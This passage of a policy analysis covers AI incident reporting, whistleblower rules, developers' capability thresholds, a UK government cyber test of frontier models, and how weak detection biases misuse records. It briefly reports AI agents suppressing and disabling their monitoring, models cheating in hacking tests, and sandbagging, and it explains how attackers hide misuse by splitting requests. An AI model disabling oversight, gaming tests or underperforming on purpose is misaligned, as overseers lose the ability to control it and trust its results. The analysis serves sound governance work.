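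Employees can also reveal what a company keeps quiet. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

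The harm-based trigger weakens this protection further. A company that keeps quiet about stolen weights has not broken the duty to report if the theft has not yet hurt anyone. An employee who discloses the theft is then protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that it creates a catastrophic danger, which is much harder to establish than the theft itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, lists New York's RAISE Act among the few frameworks with no whistleblower protection.

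Such protection matters more when regulators have no other way to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but they also say California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

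### Grouping small cases

EU financial firms must already add up computer incidents that share a root cause. One reporting threshold is a cost above €100,000. If the same faulty component causes six failures that cost €30,000 each, none of them reaches that threshold, but together they cost €180,000.

AI companies could apply this method to misuse that attackers have split into small pieces, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. Grouping requests by account or shared servers would work better than judging each request separately, at least while the attackers used a single provider.

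Attackers who use several providers can be caught this way only if the companies share and compare data about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Even then, some campaigns would escape. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado) reports that certain state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that intelligence services and journalists had to find them.

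The rule also needs a precise definition of a shared cause. If the use of AI were enough to link attacks, nearly every modern attack would belong to one enormous incident and the threshold would be meaningless. But an attacker could avoid the rule by changing a server between attacks if incidents had to match in every technical detail.

### The costs of earlier reports

Lawmakers can spend years trying to define what people must report. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The definition mattered because the draft rules would have covered about 316,000 organisations, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over 11 years. A duty limited to the handful of frontier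 AI developers would cost far less in total, but it would leave out most of the organisations that attackers break into.

Early reports may also contain details that attackers want, such as an unrepaired flaw or a way past a model's safeguards. A government office that collects them becomes a target for spies. California restricts its reports on internal risks to staff who need to know, and exempts incident reports from public records requests. This secrecy protects the details but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether developers report honestly or whether the state acts on what it learns. Publishing only the number of reports, the type of event and the response times would help attackers less, although readers might still guess which company was involved.

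A developer may also fear that opponents will use an early report against it in court, and respond by writing less down, as companies that suffer breaches do. A duty to report before harm occurs is more likely to produce candid reports if the first response to a report is questions and help, and if concealment is penalized.

### Where harm should still come first

Many false alarms are acceptable when a law only requires a confidential report, but not when it imposes a ban or a large fine. In the example of the microbe conversations, about three quarters of the reports were mistaken even after experts had reviewed them. Closing every reported account would punish roughly three innocent customers for each dangerous one, and suspending the whole model would affect millions of people. It is reasonable to require confirmed harm, or much stronger evidence of danger than a report needs, before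 taking measures like these.

Harm is also easier to prove in court than danger. A judge can examine a death certificate or a missing $25 million, while experts may disagree about whether a model's behaviour "materially increased" a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53's deception trigger, the developer makes that judgement first. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Careful lawyers could disagree about whether that was reportable.

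Compensation has to depend on harm, because its purpose is to make up for a loss. The law can still allow for hidden losses by starting the time limit for a claim when the victim discovers what happened. In California, fraud victims generally have three years from discovery to sue, so a fraudster does not escape a claim simply by keeping the fraud secret for more than three years.

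## Do developers' capability tests and thresholds escape the problem?

An AI company can measure what its model can do without waiting for somebody to misuse it. Several developers of advanced models have published frameworks with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards. Testers give the model tasks an attacker would have to carry out, such as breaking into a practice network, and compare its performance with the threshold. Spies can't lower the model's score by hiding their operations, so the company adds the safeguards when the model reaches the threshold, even if nobody has ever caught an attacker using it.

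The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that has reached High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Doubt about a model's ability can be enough to prompt action. In August 2026, OpenAI said of an upcoming model, Astra, that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls. In December 2025, it was already planning as though each new model could reach the lower level, High, in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A harm-based law, by contrast, delays the duty to act while the harm is in doubt.

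### What counts as reaching a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the companies' thresholds for hacking as of January 2026. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Must testers know how attackers perform without it? |
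|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to larger hacking operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Partly, to know what the bottlenecks are |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems; or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | No |
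| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Yes for "enhance", no for "automate" |
| Google DeepMind | Provide "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Yes |

Testers can check OpenAI's Critical level by watching the model work. Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to check because it depends on uplift, so testers also need to know how attackers perform without the model. Jackson and colleagues also criticise words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which companies rarely define. A reviewer who has to decide whether uplift is "sufficient" could be swayed by a lack of known attacks.

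Thresholds cover some kinds of misuse better than others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none specifically for fraud. Meta is an exception, with a threshold for models that can run long scams from start to finish for much less than criminals charge for such services. For most developers' models, anyone studying AI-assisted fraud still depends heavily on complaints and surveys.

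### Where recorded misuse enters the judgement

The frameworks also leave room for evidence about how people use a model. OpenAI writes that when it deploys a model, "we evaluate the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur." Anyone estimating that likelihood will probably consider how often such harms have happened before, though the wording does not mention past incidents.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a model with extra safeguards was operating within the accepted range of risk. Such evidence could include an analysis of past use. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, more explicitly allows the company to consider related incidents when judging whether its safeguards are adequate, including how common and serious those incidents have been and whether they suggest that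 attempted misuse is likely.

Developers can test a model's capabilities without detecting any misuse, but the decision about safeguards that follows may still depend on detection. Suppose a model crosses a threshold, and reviewers accept weaker safeguards because they see few attempts to misuse it. If capable groups are using stolen keys to hide their activity, the reviewers have relaxed the safeguards because of poor detection. A company would still be foolish to ignore what it learns from its own logs.

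### Zero Energy

A recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, shows how much testers can learn without a recorded attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test's simulated company network, which had strong security controls. Earlier networks of this kind contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one had none. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

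*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

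A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so the perfect score does not prove that the model always succeeds. But the advance was rapid. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold. The results mainly concern the part of the definition about new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. The evidence about zero-day exploits is more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but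 neither model solved any in the top tier, Elite. A model needs to meet only one part of OpenAI's definition to be Critical, so the result on the simulated network still counts toward that rating.

Three conditions made the break-ins easier than an attack on a real company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with either model. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

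Switching off the safeguards makes sense in a test of ability, since an attacker might bypass them or steal the model. The missing defenders leave a larger gap in the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour:

| Run | Duration | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, quickest | 5.3 hours | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 20% |
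| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 1% |

Both models succeeded every time in the test, but the older one would usually fail against this imaginary team. The real chance could be much higher or lower than 10%, and an intruder might work more slowly to attract less attention. Only a test with active defenders, or evidence from real attacks, would show how much difference defenders make.

The National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience at once. That advice did not depend on anyone having caught a criminal using either model.

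### The baseline that attackers hide

Uplift is a difference between two chances:

uplift = chance of success with AI − chance of success without AI

Testers can measure both for students by giving half of them a model and comparing the results, but they can't recruit an intelligence service's best hackers and ask them to use their secret tools. They may hire former officers instead, but those officers may not know the service's current methods or be free to use them. Testers then have to guess the second term. The figures below are invented.

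| Actor | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, measured | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| State service, as testers imagine it | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| State service with better secret methods than they imagine | 74% | 75% | 1 point |
| State service with worse methods than they imagine | 40% | 75% | 35 points |

Secrecy can therefore make testers overestimate uplift as well as underestimate it. It can also make the "with AI" figure wrong. If the service combines the model with private tools that testers lack, its chance of success might be 95% instead of 75%.

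Some companies use a baseline that outsiders can check. Amazon's threshold concerns help for a moderately skilled attacker beyond "other publicly available research or tools". This baseline is practical, but it reveals little about an attacker whose tools are not public. Magic, an AI coding company, sets its threshold at a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker must spend to find new zero-days or break into critical infrastructure. Advertised prices of several million dollars for an iPhone exploit give a rough idea of what buyers pay, but they include the seller's profit and don't show what a state spends to find a flaw on its own.

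Jackson and colleagues identify another problem with baselines. Most frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems, not with people working without AI. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time without AI, and three successive models raise this to 20%, 30% and 40%. If the threshold is an improvement of 15 percentage points over the previous model, none reaches it, although together they quadruple the attackers' success rate. Comparing every model with people working without AI would avoid this, but that comparison becomes harder to make as fewer attackers work without AI.

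Absolute thresholds don't need a baseline. If a model can break into a well-defended network by itself, its owner has that ability, whatever methods the owner used before. But such a threshold may overstate how much danger the model adds when the people most likely to use it could already do the same work.

### Attackers with more money than the testers

A tester who fails to get a dangerous result from a model has shown only that the model did not produce one under those conditions. Jackson and colleagues describe capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, much as an incident count is a minimum for harm. They warn that tests often underestimate what determined attackers could achieve by combining a model with existing tools.

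Money is one reason capability tests may not show everything a model can do. Standard tests limit how much computing power an AI agent can use, and the AI Security Institute has shown that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and how fast models appear to be improving. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That estimate applied to models limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. In tests on an earlier simulated network, the institute let some models use up to 100 million tokens.

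An attacker can also make more attempts than a tester. If a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, ten test runs have a 35% chance of producing no successes, while an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 99.5% chance of at least one. This comparison assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, as in a simulation with no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a real company, an early failure might alert the defenders and end the operation.

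A positive result needs checking as well. The institute found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, and a model that takes a shortcut may get credit for a skill it hasn't shown. A test can also understate a model's ability if the model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute has compared ten ways to detect it.

Tests have one large advantage over provider logs, because researchers can test a model that anyone can download, even though nobody can see how people use it privately. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading commercial models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, attackers could start running an equally capable model privately between about March and June 2027. The institute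 cautions that the comparison does not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

When Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry published *The PPOu Framework* in 2024, providers had released few detailed cases of AI-assisted hacking. The paper proposes organising evidence about malicious use into three stages of investigation. Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful task at all, performance is how well it does the task, and observed use is whether people use it for that purpose in practice.

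A lack of incidents doesn't change the evidence of plausibility or performance. It also doesn't settle whether the threat is in use, unless investigators would probably have noticed. The danger is that readers will take a threat seriously only after someone observes its use. For hacking in general, there is now evidence at all three stages, since AI agents have broken into practice networks and providers have caught spies using their models. For secret stocks of AI-built exploits, there is good evidence of plausibility and some of performance, but almost none of use beyond the one group that Anthropic found. Readers who wait for observed use would rank the secret stocks as the smaller threat because their owners are better at hiding them.

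### Putting probabilities on a threshold

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no thresholds with probabilities from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a probability for each variable's possible states. For phishing, the variables might include how convincing a model's messages are, how skilled the attackers are and how many messages the defenders detect. An analyst who enters new evidence about one variable can recalculate the probabilities for the others, including the probability that the risk has become intolerable.

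This approach can work without a history of disasters because experts can supply estimates where data are missing. It also requires analysts to state their assumptions, so others can challenge them. But recorded incidents can still influence which scenarios analysts choose and what estimates experts give.

Jackson and colleagues chose phishing partly because companies had reported so much AI use in scams. Phishing is among the easiest attacks to see because victims receive the messages. They also argue that existing thresholds focus too much on novel attacks and too little on common ones. That may be right, but the attacks that look common are the ones investigators record. A company that redesigned its thresholds around them might overlook a method that looks rare but that capable groups use often.

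The evidence for the phishing network depends on detection to varying degrees. In one experiment, AI-written messages tailored to the recipient persuaded 54% of people to click a link, about the same share as messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Undetected attacks cannot bias that result. The network could also include a count of phishing attacks, which rose from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. That count includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and it begins more than two years before ChatGPT, so by itself it is weak evidence of AI's effect.

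An absence of incidents can distort the network's output if analysts enter it carelessly. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving an expert's estimate the weight of a certain number of observations. Suppose experts think 20% of capable groups use AI to find zero-days, and the analyst gives this estimate the weight of ten observed groups, two of which use AI. Investigators then study 40 more groups and find no sign of AI use in any of them. If the analyst enters all 40 as non-users, the estimate falls to 2 in 50, or 4%. But if investigators would recognise AI use in only 5% of the groups that use it, the estimate should fall only to about 17%.

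The remedy is to model detection as a separate variable between what attackers do and what the record contains. Standard software will not add this variable automatically. The algorithm that Jackson and colleagues suggest for combining expert estimates with field data can handle missing data, but its usual form assumes that the data are missing at random, which is not true of covert operations.

Detection also matters when analysts check the finished network, because one proposed check is whether it correctly predicts new incidents. If a network predicted 50 AI-assisted intrusions by state services and 50 took place, but investigators found only two, the network would appear to have failed. Analysts should therefore compare the two recorded cases with the number they would expect investigators to find, which is 2.5 if each intrusion has a 5% chance of being detected.

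### Abilities that nobody uses

Capability tests alone can exaggerate risk, because a model's dangerous abilities do not always lead to harm. Attackers may ignore a model that can find zero-days because stolen passwords are cheaper. They may also lack access to the model, distrust its work or fail to make money from its output. Safeguards against a threat that never materialises still hinder the security staff who defend networks, because they need many of the same abilities as attackers.

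Only evidence from outside the laboratory can reveal these mistakes, and failed attacks can provide it as well as successful ones. If companies found AI agents failing repeatedly against ordinary defences, that would be good reason to think the simulated network had been too easy. The errors that the Taiwan operator's AI agents made are evidence of this kind, though those agents ran on a weaker model than Astra.

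### Combining tests with records

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Tests mainly provide evidence about the share that succeed, and records of misuse mainly about the number of attempts. A lack of recorded attempts can lower the estimate of how many people are trying, but it is no reason to think the model has become less capable.

Suppose a realistic test suggests that half of all attempts would succeed, and investigators find no attempts in a year. If they would notice half of all attempts, they can be fairly confident that there were no more than four, of which about two would have succeeded. If they would notice only 5%, there could have been as many as 58 attempts and 29 successes. Finding none might justify lighter safeguards in the first case but not in the second.

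| Test | Record of misuse | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability found | Misuse found | Keep the safeguards and repair the weaknesses that attackers used |
| Dangerous ability found | None found, detection poor | Keep the safeguards and improve detection |
| Dangerous ability found | None found, detection good | Consider relaxing the safeguards that cost honest users most |
| No dangerous ability found | Misuse found | Investigate what the test missed and repeat it |
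| No dangerous ability found | None found | Retest with more computing power and better tools |

One confirmed attack can show that a reassuring capability test was wrong, because the model did what testers thought it could not do, but an absence of attacks cannot show in the same way that an alarming test was wrong.

Before a developer treats a lack of detected misuse as evidence, it can measure how often it would catch some kinds of misuse. It could hire a team to misuse its service in secret, using accounts that look stolen and requests split into harmless pieces, and count how many of these mock operations its investigators catch. If they caught 45 of 50, a year with no real cases found would be meaningful evidence about misuse of that service by similar methods. If they caught only three, the company would have little reason to loosen its safeguards. The test would not measure how often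 anyone notices misuse of a stolen copy of the model, so even a perfect score would not justify relaxing the security around the model's weights.
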